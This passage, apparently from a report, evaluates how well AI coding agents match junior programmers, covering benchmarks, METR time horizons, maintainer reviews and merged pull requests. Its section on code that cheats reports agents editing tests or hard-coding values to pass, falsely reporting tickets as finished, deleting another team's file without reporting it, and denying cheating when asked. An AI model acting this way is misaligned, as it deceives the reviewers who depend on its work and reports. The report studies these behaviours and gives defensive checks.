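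| FrontierCode | Changes specified by maintainers | 150 in version 1.1 | Weighted checklist, zero for any blocking fault (version 1.1) | 49.1% on version 2.0, Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 |

The falling percentages down the table don't measure how far agents are from doing a junior's job, because a junior would fail most FrontierSWE projects. An employer needs a score on junior-level tasks alone, and the benchmarks rarely provide enough information to calculate one. Of the seven benchmarks whose task data Berndt and colleagues examined, only two recorded difficulty. Terminal-Bench includes an estimate of how long an expert would need, while SWE-bench Pro only marks some tasks as hard.

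### Whether the score belongs to the model

Even with perfect tests, a single score may not measure what it is labelled as measuring. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that coding benchmarks are poorly matched to how people now build software. They work at Tessl, a London company that has built its own system for coordinating coding agents. This gives them some stake in the idea that the model is only one part of the product, but their evidence for it is strong.

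On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an agent performs by typing commands, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 58.0% in Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code, and 79.8% in another harness, ForgeCode. The gap of almost 22 points must come from the harness and its settings. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports a similar gap for OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 nano, which scored 37.4% in a basic harness and 52.1% in OpenAI's Codex. A headline such as "model X scores 65%" therefore describes the model together with its harness and settings, and comparing two such headlines may reveal little about the two models.

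Gorinova and colleagues also object to scoring every solution with tests written for one reference solution. Those tests can reject a good alternative, as OpenAI's audits confirmed, and they can't show whether the new code fits the software's design. Developers often want an agent to choose that design, and no single reference covers all the reasonable choices. Finally, they object that a failed task doesn't show which part of the AI system failed. The model may have reasoned badly, or the harness may have cut off an important file. They want benchmark operators to publish the full set-up behind each score, accept different correct solutions, and test the parts of a system separately as well as together.

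The best reply is that people use the whole system, so its score is the one that matters. Gorinova and colleagues accept this, and object only to relying on such scores alone or crediting them to the model. For an employer, the reply is mostly right, because a company buys a whole agent and has little reason to care which component deserves the credit. But the reply only helps if the company will use the system that was tested, with the same harness and settings, and published scores often don't meet that condition.

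The reply doesn't address the complaint about reference solutions. Using a reference is still defensible when a task is narrow enough to have only one right outcome, as many junior tickets are. Once somebody has decided that invoices use the customer's local date, a test can check the printed date and ignore how the code produced it. The problem with SWE-bench is that researchers judged every solution to a task using tests written to check one particular pull request.

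### Testing an agent on the company's own tickets

A company can avoid many of these problems by using tickets from its own backlog to test the agent it intends to buy. The aim is to repeat the SWE-bench procedure with better tasks and fairer scoring.

The tickets should be newer than the model's training data, which ends at a knowledge cutoff that developers publish. For Claude Fable 5.1 the cutoff is June 2026, so a company testing that model in December could use tickets from July onwards. Private code is less likely than public code to be in the training data, but checking the date is easy and removes most of the doubt. The company should then take a random sample of all the tickets its juniors received in that period, including those they gave up on.

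For each ticket, the tester restores the code to how it was on the day the junior started work on it. The tester also deletes the later change history and any comments that reveal the answer, and blocks access to the live codebase, since an agent that can find the real fix may copy it. If the junior needed a decision from a colleague, the tester can keep that decision ready and share it only if the agent asks.

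The company needs to write down its scoring rules before the first run, so that evaluators are less tempted to forgive an agent's near miss or exclude an awkward ticket afterwards. For the invoice ticket, the rule might be that the March 31 test passes, the finance reports stay the same, and a reviewer would merge the change after at most one small correction. The company should confirm that the new test fails on the old code and passes on the junior's final version. Writing a second correct solution in a different style also helps, because a test that rejects it is too strict. Reviewers should not know whether a person or an agent wrote the change.

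An agent's results vary between runs, so each ticket needs several runs with the same model, harness, settings and spending limit. The company should report the average result, not the best one. On the January 2026 bugs, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 52.9% of tasks on an average attempt and 70.8% at least once in five attempts. The higher figure is relevant only if something other than a senior engineer can reliably pick out the successful attempt.

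Suppose a company tests an agent once on each of 50 tickets, and reviewers accept 35 of the changes. The success rate *p* is 70%. The standard error, a measure of how much that rate would vary between samples of *n* tickets, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.7 × 0.3/50) ≈ 0.065, or 6.5 percentage points.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about 13 points, so the agent's true success rate on this kind of ticket could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 83%.

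Running each ticket five times reduces the margin of error less than one might expect, because repeated attempts at one ticket provide very little information about the others. The correct method is to calculate a success rate for each ticket, find the standard deviation of those 50 rates, and divide it by √50 to get the standard error. Suppose the agent always succeeds on 30 tickets, always fails on 10, succeeds three times out of five on another five, and twice out of five on the last five. The average is still 70%. The standard deviation is 0.41, so the standard error is 5.7 points and the margin is about 11. Putting all 250 attempts into the formula as if they were separate tickets would wrongly give a margin of about 6 points. To get the margin down to 5 points with one run per ticket, the company would need about 320 tickets.

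Published standard errors can leave out the uncertainty that comes from testing on few tasks. Wizwand lists a standard error of 1.06 points for Claude Opus 4.6 on the January bugs, but the percentages are consistent with only 48 tasks, each attempted five times. With so few tasks, the choice of bugs alone creates a standard error of at least 5 points, so the 1.06 points must describe only the variation between runs.

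The company also needs a human score to compare with the agent's. It can apply the same rule to the juniors' original work on the 50 tickets, by asking whether the first version they submitted needed more than one small correction. Imagine that the juniors pass on 40 tickets and the agent, in a single run, passes on 35. Both pass on 30, only the juniors on 10, only the agent on 5, and neither on 5. The difference between their scores comes entirely from the 15 tickets that only one of them passed. The juniors are ahead by 10 points, with a standard error of √(15 − 5²/50)/50, or 7.6 points. The 95% range runs from the agent being 25 points worse to its being 5 points better. A company with these results could rule out that the agent is much better than its juniors, but it would need more tickets to tell whether the agent is any worse.

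## Measuring how long a task the system can finish, and how often

When a company tests an agent on 50 tickets, the overall success rate doesn't show whether the agent does worse on longer jobs. An agent with a rate of 70% might finish every half-hour fix and fail every two-day job, or its failures might have little to do with length. The non-profit METR combines task length and success rate in a measure called the time horizon. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts the system will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%.

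METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), and its chart of time horizons is now one of the best-known in AI. The chart supports a much narrower claim than that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, though Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that people often post it with that suggestion.

### From timed experts to a curve

METR first measures how long each task takes a person. In early 2026 its suite had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, ranging from about a second to more than 20 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organisation pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent. METR then takes the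 geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one engineer needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, whereas the ordinary average would be 2.5.

According to Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), 29% of tasks have no usable human times, so METR relies on an expert's estimate for those. Long tasks are the least likely to have human times. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, which describes the early 2026 suite, reports them for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

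The agent then attempts every task, usually six or eight times. A program marks each run as a success or a failure, and reviewers check for runs in which the agent tricked the scoring program. Finally, METR fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of human time. Using the logarithm means that going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten to twenty. The formula for the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

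*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*).

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, because when *t* equals *h* the formula gives 1/(1 + 1), or one half. *β* sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. Setting *p* to 0.8 and solving for *t* gives the 80% horizon, *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*).

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the task would take a person, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

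### What the curve means for a week of tickets

In February 2026 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 14.5 hours and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 3 minutes. Anyone with both numbers can work out the whole curve. The slope is

*β* = ln 4 / ln(870 minutes / 63 minutes) = 1.386/2.625 ≈ 0.53.

For a 40-hour task, (40/14.5)^0.53 is about 1.71, so the chance of success is 1/2.71, or 37%. For a 15-minute task, the same calculation gives about 90%. The curve is quite shallow, so making a task 160 times as long cuts the success rate by a bit more than half. The system sometimes fails even very short tasks.

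In March, METR found a mistake in its fitting method. A penalty had made every curve slightly too shallow, which raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models. The correction lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon to 11 hours 59 minutes, and METR's later analysis implies an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. With those values, *β* is about 0.60, and the chance of finishing a 40-hour task falls to 33%.

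By November the best models had a horizon of about a work week. The last column below is only an illustration of such a model, assuming a 50% horizon of 40 hours and the same slope as the corrected curve for Opus 4.6.

| Time a human expert needs | Opus 4.6, February estimate | Opus 4.6, corrected | Illustration: 40-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 90% | 91% | 95% |
| 1 hour | 80% | 81% | 90% |
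| 4 hours | 66% | 66% | 80% |
| 8 hours | 58% | 56% | 72% |
| 40 hours | 37% | 33% | 50% |

Suppose a junior programmer's 40-hour week consists of 14 tickets: eight that take an hour each, four that take four hours each and two that take a day each. If the tickets were like METR's tasks, Opus 4.6 would be expected to finish about ten of them, totaling 26 hours of work. The model with the 40-hour horizon would be expected to finish about twelve, totaling 31 or 32 hours. If failures are independent, the chance of finishing the whole week's tickets without a failure would be about 1% for Opus 4.6 and 9% for the stronger model.

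So even with a horizon of a full week, the agent would leave about two tickets unfinished or wrong, and somebody would have to find out which two. Finding them could take the most effort, because many developers see agents report incomplete work as finished.

Failures are at least fairly consistent. METR looked at how GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across 26 AI models, Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs of one model on one task all had the same result in 83% of cases. If the runs were independent, the figure would be about 60%. A team may therefore be able to learn which kinds of ticket its agent can handle, but an agent that fails a ticket will often fail it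 again.

### When 80% is not enough

An 80% success rate can be good enough when failures are obvious and easy to undo. If an agent's change to a web page puts a button in the wrong place, the reviewer sees it and rejects the change. The same rate is less acceptable when the agent edits code that calculates tax, because mistakes there are harder to notice and undo. In a list of the time horizon paper's limitations published by METR (2026), one of the paper's main authors wrote that some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more before they are worth automating, because reliability is critical and the result is hard to check.

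The formula gives a horizon for any success rate. On the corrected curve for Opus 4.6, the 90% horizon is about 18 minutes, the 98% horizon is about one minute and the 99% horizon is 19 seconds. The last two are too uncertain to take literally. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would take around 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with almost none of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

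The 80% horizon depends partly on the 50% one, because both come from the same curve, which has only two adjustable numbers and can't fit easy and hard tasks separately. A model that gets better at very long tasks can therefore end up with a lower 80% horizon, even if it has become no worse at short ones. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, since the 50% and 80% trends have been very similar. That is a reasonable guess about growth, but an employer can't use it to work out how long a task is safe to hand over today.

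A company that needs very high reliability has to test the agent on many of its own tickets. Fourteen successes in a row show with 95% confidence that an agent's success rate is above 80%, because an agent with a true rate of 80% would do this only 4% of the time. To show that the rate is above 99%, the company would need 299 successes in a row.

### A new hire, a contractor or an established employee

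METR times people who have never seen the task before. It therefore thinks its two-hour tasks are best understood as work that a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours. An employee who knew the project would probably be faster, so a horizon of eight hours doesn't mean that an agent can do eight hours of an established employee's work.

The comparison with juniors holds for their first few weeks, when they are as new to the code as a contractor. A junior who has been on the team for a year knows where the invoice code is and remembers that the finance reports share a function with it. A ticket might take that junior one hour and a contractor four. The right row in the table for that ticket is the four-hour one, where the corrected curve for Opus 4.6 gives 66%, compared with 81% in the one-hour row.

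There is also an error in the other direction, because METR's contractors are more experienced than a junior. A ticket that takes a beginner four hours may be a one-hour task on METR's scale. The size of both effects is unknown for juniors, and they could roughly cancel out in the first year. An employer who wants to use the curve should have an experienced outsider do a sample of the company's tickets and record how long they take, since a junior's own times could overstate or understate a ticket's length on METR's scale.

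The comparison also shows that juniors can stay ahead of an agent for a while, because they build up knowledge of the company and an agent has only what the team writes down.

### The update of November 2026

By spring 2026 the best models were getting too good for METR's tasks. None of the tasks took more than 30 hours, and from May METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. On November 20 it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones.

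Progress on tasks with a checkable answer had not slowed. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task models could finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

That is much faster than METR's long-run trend, a doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. But the rate depends on the starting year. Using the same suite, METR got 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024, so 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is not clearly a new acceleration. Progress was still faster than some specialists expected. In early 2026 a METR employee calculated in *i underestimated ai capabilities again* that the older trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. The best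 models reached about twice that weeks before the year ended.

Models did worse on tasks that need judgment. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, which is part of its own researchers' job, and had those researchers score the designs. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another exercise, models scored philosophical arguments and did this less well than humans.

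Press accounts differ on how close the models came. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Faisal reports that no model clears the bar on work that needs judgment. In both accounts the models have improved, but METR would not yet give them this part of its work.

The gap probably comes partly from training, because reinforcement learning is harder to apply without automatic scoring, and nobody has a program that checks whether a new test is worth running. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is joining the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed the more creative tasks and was not surprised that models did poorly on open-ended ones. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

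Designing tests for AI models isn't part of a junior programmer's job, so these results don't count directly against an agent that works on ordinary tickets. They matter more for vague tickets like the invoice one, where no automated test could have shown that somebody needed to ask which time zone the company wanted.

### Whether the numbers hold up

METR's horizon estimates are imprecise, as METR often points out. Its January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 5 hours 20 minutes, with a 95% range from under 3 hours to over 12. The biggest source of uncertainty is the choice of tasks. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning tasks that the model was very good at. Anthropic said it had not trained on them.

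The shape of the fitted curve also affects the horizon. In one experiment, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This was strictly better than its real performance, yet its 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. The logistic formula predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, so when a model does fail a few, the whole curve has to flatten to fit them. A flatter curve predicts more success on very long tasks and less on medium ones. Other reasonable curves also tend to lower the 50% horizon and raise the 80% one. For an employer this is mildly encouraging, because the 80% figure is the more useful of the two.

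Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, questioned the curve more thoroughly in October. METR assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and estimated the relationship from the data with a spline, a smooth curve that can bend in several places. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. To test the spline, they fitted each method to part of the data and used it to predict the rest. Their two versions did better than a METR-style curve on all 12 measures of accuracy.

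Their correction mostly affects older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and they don't dispute the exponential growth. But if a 25-minute fix is hardly more difficult for an agent than a 3-minute one, length is a poor guide to which small tickets a team should delegate. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that there is no reason to assume the steady relationship continues for much longer tasks. The November horizons depend on such tasks, so a horizon of a week is less certain than one of a few hours.

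METR's analysis treats the time a person needs for each task as exact, even if only two people did the task or nobody did. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in those times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the times as large as the typical difference between one person and another would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

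Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If a person gives up after six hours, the task probably takes longer than that, but METR ignores the attempt. METR had already acknowledged that including such attempts would increase its estimates of task length. It left them out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. METR may also have had stronger people working on the harder tasks, a possible bias that ErnestScribbler could not test. This could change the doubling time as well.

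These checks give mostly consistent results. The growth rate so far is well supported, but any single horizon could easily be off by a factor of two, so a 20% longer horizon is not a good reason for an employer to choose one model over another.

It is harder to say whether the growth will continue. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), a reanalysis from February, found that METR's data were also compatible with a plateau. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four models that matched the past equally well but made very different forecasts. METR replies that it has seen no sign of a slowdown, and that the early part of a curve that later levels off looks just like an exponential. The November results support METR so far, but they can't rule out a later plateau.

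The chart may understate progress, because it uses the same success rate at every task length, and people don't finish every week-long task either. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that trends at a fixed success rate are therefore a poor guide to how soon AI will match people. Comparing the system with people's own success rate is the right test for a junior's job, but the paper acknowledges that this needs better data on how often people fail.

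### Clean tasks and messy work

The statistical problems are much less serious than the complaint that METR's tasks are unrealistically clean. Each task is self-contained, has clear instructions and comes with a program that checks whether the answer is right. Most real tickets lack at least one of these features.

METR agrees with much of this. It found in its original paper that agents did worse on messier tasks, and in later work that their performance dropped substantially when it judged the result as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Maintainers of real projects also reject a good deal of code that passes its tests. The problem is hard to fix, according to METR's list of limitations, because AI companies can train on any task that a program can grade. An automatically graded test will therefore tend to overstate what models can do unless its tasks are more realistic than the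 companies' own.

Outside METR's suite, task length can also be a poor guide to whether a model will succeed. On the freelance jobs in SWE-Lancer, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's chance of completing it, although a higher price should usually mean more hours of work. The METR author could not explain this. For tasks that require using a computer by looking at the screen, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. Those results are from before 2026 and the horizons have probably grown since, but a junior programmer does this kind of work too, for example when clicking through an online shop to reproduce a bug.

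New data from AI companies suggest that models do much worse on messy work than on clean work. In November OpenAI reported that its models did worse on tasks its employees had assigned than on METR's original tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared OpenAI's and Google's internal horizons with METR's trend. The trend predicted an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons were about 12 minutes and 9 minutes.

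The ratios are uncertain because METR didn't measure the 26.7 hours directly. That figure was converted into METR's units from scores on another index of AI ability. The companies' tasks may also be harder than a junior's, since much of the work is research, and some may have been impossible for anyone. But the gap remains without the converted figure. In early 2026 Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes on METR's own tasks, almost six times OpenAI's later figure for real work.

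Naam concludes that METR's chart is badly misleading about what AI can do now. This is a fair criticism of people who think a one-week horizon means they can hand over a week of work. It is less fair to METR, which had written in January that a system's horizon does not mean people can delegate any shorter task to it. For an employer, the table of success rates is best treated as an upper estimate for well-specified tickets. If a company's tickets were as hard for an agent as OpenAI's internal tasks, an agent with a published horizon of a week might be dependable only on jobs of about 15 minutes.

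## Checking whether the finished code would be accepted

Almost every success rate in the last two sections comes from automated scoring, but on a real team a person decides whether a change goes into the shared code. That person can reject a change that passes every test, as happened with the junior's first version of the invoice fix. An agent's version could pass the same tests and have quite different problems from the junior's.

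The AI system's code could pass the March 31 test and still have any of four problems. The system might write its own function for converting UTC to local time when the company already has one. The invoices would be right today, but the next programmer to correct a time-zone bug would probably correct only one of the two copies. The system might ignore a house convention, such as keeping all date formats in one settings file. It might not allow for customers who have never entered an address, which would crash their invoice page. Or it might find the time zone by taking a customer number from the page's web address without checking who is logged in, so anyone who changed the number could read somebody else's invoice.

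### What maintainers thought of code that passed

In March 2026 METR published a study that measured this gap directly. METR asked maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a public project, whether they would merge agents' solutions to SWE-bench Verified tasks. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes by five models, of which Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the oldest and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the newest. Nearly all the changes had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each one.

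METR also gave the maintainers 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had merged years before. They would have merged only 68%, so some of their rejections reflect strictness or taste. METR therefore divided every result by 68%. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score is 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' passing changes. Scores based on the maintainers' decisions were on average 24 percentage points lower than the automated scores (standard error 2.7 points). For Claude Sonnet 4.5, METR calculated a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes from the automated scores and about 8 minutes from the maintainers' decisions, though both estimates are rough because the tasks cover a narrow range of lengths.

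For each rejection, the maintainers gave a main reason: poor code quality, damage to other code, or failure to solve the problem. The mix of reasons changed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing changes that didn't do what the bug report asked. Claude Opus 4's main improvement was producing working code, though of poor quality, where earlier models had failed outright. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved the quality. GPT-5 was well behind the Anthropic models on quality.

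Newer models did better with the maintainers, but their automated scores rose about 10 points a year faster. This is weak evidence that the gap is widening. The difference has a standard error of 5.5 points, and when METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, it shrank to 4 points with a standard error of 12.

The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a junior gets the reviewer's comments and tries again. METR says its result is not a limit on what the models can do. This matters for the threshold in this report, which allows one small correction. METR's data give a rough idea of how much a correction would help. Before any adjustment, the gap between the two kinds of scoring was 35 points. It fell to 24 points when METR also counted changes that maintainers rated more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, so small corrections might have closed about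 a third of the gap.

The study improved on one from 2025, in which METR's own staff reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks. Human solutions to those tasks averaged over 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the 2026 study. The smaller tasks are much closer to a junior programmer's tickets, and the gap was still there. But the newest model in the 2026 study dates from September 2025, and models have since improved quickly on FrontierCode, which also grades quality. The share that maintainers would reject today is probably lower than half, though nobody can say by how much without repeating the study.

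### Pull requests in real projects

Public projects provide far more data, because agents have opened many pull requests on GitHub since 2025. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) covers 9,428 of them from 489 popular Python projects, up to November 2025. The projects merged 77% overall, but the rate varied widely between tools.

| Tool | Pull requests | Merged | Share merged |
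|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6,057 | 5,451 | 90% |
| Claude Code | 219 | 166 | 76% |
| GitHub Copilot | 1,259 | 874 | 69% |
| Cursor | 541 | 291 | 54% |
| Devin | 1,355 | 512 | 38% |

A tool that people use to fix typing errors will look better than one they use for new features, so these results are not a ranking of quality. Developers choose what to delegate, and in this sample they mostly chose documentation, tests and updates to outside software packages. Projects often merged more than 90% of the agents' changes to packages and build settings, but only roughly 60% to 80% of those that added functions or altered the user interface, and fewer still of those that connected a program to a language model.

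Acceptance also varies by project. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at agents' attempts to make programs run faster and found that how often a project had merged agents' earlier pull requests predicted acceptance better than any measured property of the fix. Projects that had merged at most 40% of those earlier requests accepted 33% of the fixes, while those that had merged over 90% accepted 84%.

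A merge doesn't always mean a responsible reviewer approved the change, either. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* found no human reviewer on GitHub for 44% of 230 merged agent pull requests from May and June 2026. Half of the Codex pull requests were merged within 11 minutes. The developer who ran the agent may have read the code before opening the pull request, and may also have thrown away worse attempts that aren't in the data. Rejections are just as hard to interpret, since many agent pull requests fail only because reviewers abandon them or somebody else has already made the same change.

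Two findings are more relevant to the question about juniors. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) covers only fixes, which resemble a junior's tickets more than documentation does. Projects rejected 46% of the fixes from Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a comparison by Watanabe and colleagues of pull requests by the same people in the same projects. Those written with Claude Code were merged less often than those written by hand. This comparison controls for differences between developers and between projects, but people may still have given the agent different work from what they kept for themselves.

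### What happens after the merge

If reviewers were letting bad code through, later programmers should have to replace it sooner. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tracked the lines that 2,802 merged pull requests added to 215 projects. By the end of 2025, at least five months after the merge, programmers had changed or deleted 28% of the agents' lines and 34.5% of the lines written by humans. These averages weight each pull request equally.

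Most of the difference came from agents that a developer supervises, such as Copilot and Codex. Within the same project, these agents' lines were changed at a rate about 24% lower than that of human-written lines. Devin, which developers leave to work alone, showed no clear difference. Because earlier studies had reached conflicting answers, Rahman and colleagues then repeated the analysis in 88 ways. The supervised agents' lines nearly always had a lower rate of change than human-written lines. For Devin, the result depended on whether the statistics wrongly treated thousands of lines from one project as independent evidence.

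Programmers sometimes leave code alone because they are afraid to touch it or have forgotten it exists, so long-lived code isn't necessarily good. Defects are a more direct measure, but the studies disagree. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with 2,275 human ones and found that the agents' were about as likely to introduce bugs, or slightly less likely. Rahman and colleagues describe a study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues in which the odds of needing a fix within 30 days were 1.62 times as high for agents. If 10 in 100 human pull requests needed such a fix, about 15 in 100 from agents would.

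The two studies define a defect differently, so both could be right. Both cover only merged code, which has already passed whatever review it got. They suggest that agents' code is not dramatically worse than people's once somebody has filtered it, but they can't show what would happen if a company stopped filtering. SWE-chat, a Stanford collection of 6,000 real sessions with coding agents, gives some idea of how much people filter. Bhati reports that only 44% of the code the agents produced there ended up in the users' saved changes.

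There is less evidence on security, and it is less reassuring. In SWE-chat, agent-written code had more vulnerabilities than human-written code. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding about problems that agents introduced and that programs scanning for common faults flagged. Of these, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the projects. Many of the problems that scanners flag are harmless, but scanners are easy to run on every change, so a company that uses agents has little excuse for not running them.

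### Code that cheats

Some bad changes are mistakes, but in others the agent passes the check without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. An agent that can't get the March 31 test to pass might change the test to expect April 1, or add a line that prints "March 31" for the specific order used in the test. It might also skip the hard part and report the ticket as finished.

In early December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates for AI agents in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios take place in 11 simulated work environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). An agent can cheat by tampering with the scoring, by reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose,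 or by crossing a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The highest rates were 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so the order of the best few models may be due to chance, but the gap between 4% and 60% is far too large for that.

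Buyers can use these rates as a reason to avoid some models, but not to estimate how often an agent will cheat on their own tickets. The test scenarios presumably offer a tempting shortcut more often than ordinary work does, and most of a junior programmer's tickets have an honest solution that a good model can find. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private ones to AI developers.

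The wording of the task also affects whether agents cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of the agents cheated in the first round, before any had seen another's work. A team that tells its agent to "make the tests pass" may be encouraging it to cheat too, and would do better to describe the result it wants.

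Asking the agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on hacking tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. The log of what the agent did is better evidence than its account. NIST, the American standards agency, searched such logs with an automated tool and had people confirm every case of cheating the tool found, but warned that the tool could have missed some.

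A company can also plant a shortcut to see whether the agent takes it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in programming tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. In a trial on old tickets, the tester could leave a file called `expected_results` where the agent will find it, then record whether the agent opens it. The instructions should say that the file is off limits, because otherwise a sensible programmer might open it too.

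### A checklist for the reviewer

Most of these checks also apply to a junior programmer's code, but the checks on tests and logs deserve more time when an agent wrote the code.

1. Read the ticket before the agent's summary, and decide what a correct result would look like. If the ticket leaves something open, such as whose time zone to use, find out who made the decision.
2. Try a case that the tests don't cover. For the invoice, that could be a customer in Tokyo or one with no address.
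3. Look at every change to an existing test. An agent that has deleted, skipped or loosened one needs a good reason.
4. Run the new tests on the old code, where they should fail. Then check that they compare the result with a definite expected value. Bhati cites research by Chen and colleagues in which many of the tests that agents wrote mainly displayed what the program was doing.
5. Search the change for values copied from the tests, and for code that catches an error and carries on as if nothing had happened.
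6. Search the codebase for an existing function that does the same job.
7. Ask about every changed file that the ticket doesn't explain. In Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a collection of 3,607 complaints about AI agents, 43% involved an agent doing more than the user wanted and only about 1% involved tampering with tests. Nobody has verified the complaints, and users can't report cheating they didn't notice.
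8. Find what else uses the code that changed. This is how the senior engineer caught the problem with the finance reports.
9. Follow any data that comes from outside the program, and check who is allowed to see the result. Look for new packages and for passwords in the code, and run a security scanner.
10. Compare the agent's claims with its log. If it says all the tests passed, the log should contain that run, and it should come after the last edit.

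### Full review, a second model or a sample

A senior engineer usually reads everything a junior submits, so needing the same review doesn't make an agent worse than a junior. Full human review is also the safest choice for a new agent. But an agent can open more pull requests in a day than a junior does in a month, and seniors who have to read them all will either delay the work or start skimming.

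Using another model as the reviewer removes the bottleneck, but the company has to know how good that reviewer is. Suppose 30 of an agent's 100 changes are faulty. A second model that catches 80% of the faulty changes and wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones will approve 69 changes, of which 6 are faulty, or about 9%. If it tends to miss the same kinds of faults as the first model and catches only half, it will approve 78 changes, of which 15 are faulty, or 19%. A team can estimate the catch rate by giving the model old pull requests with known faults. Using a model from a different AI developer may help, though both models can still misread a vague ticket in the same way.

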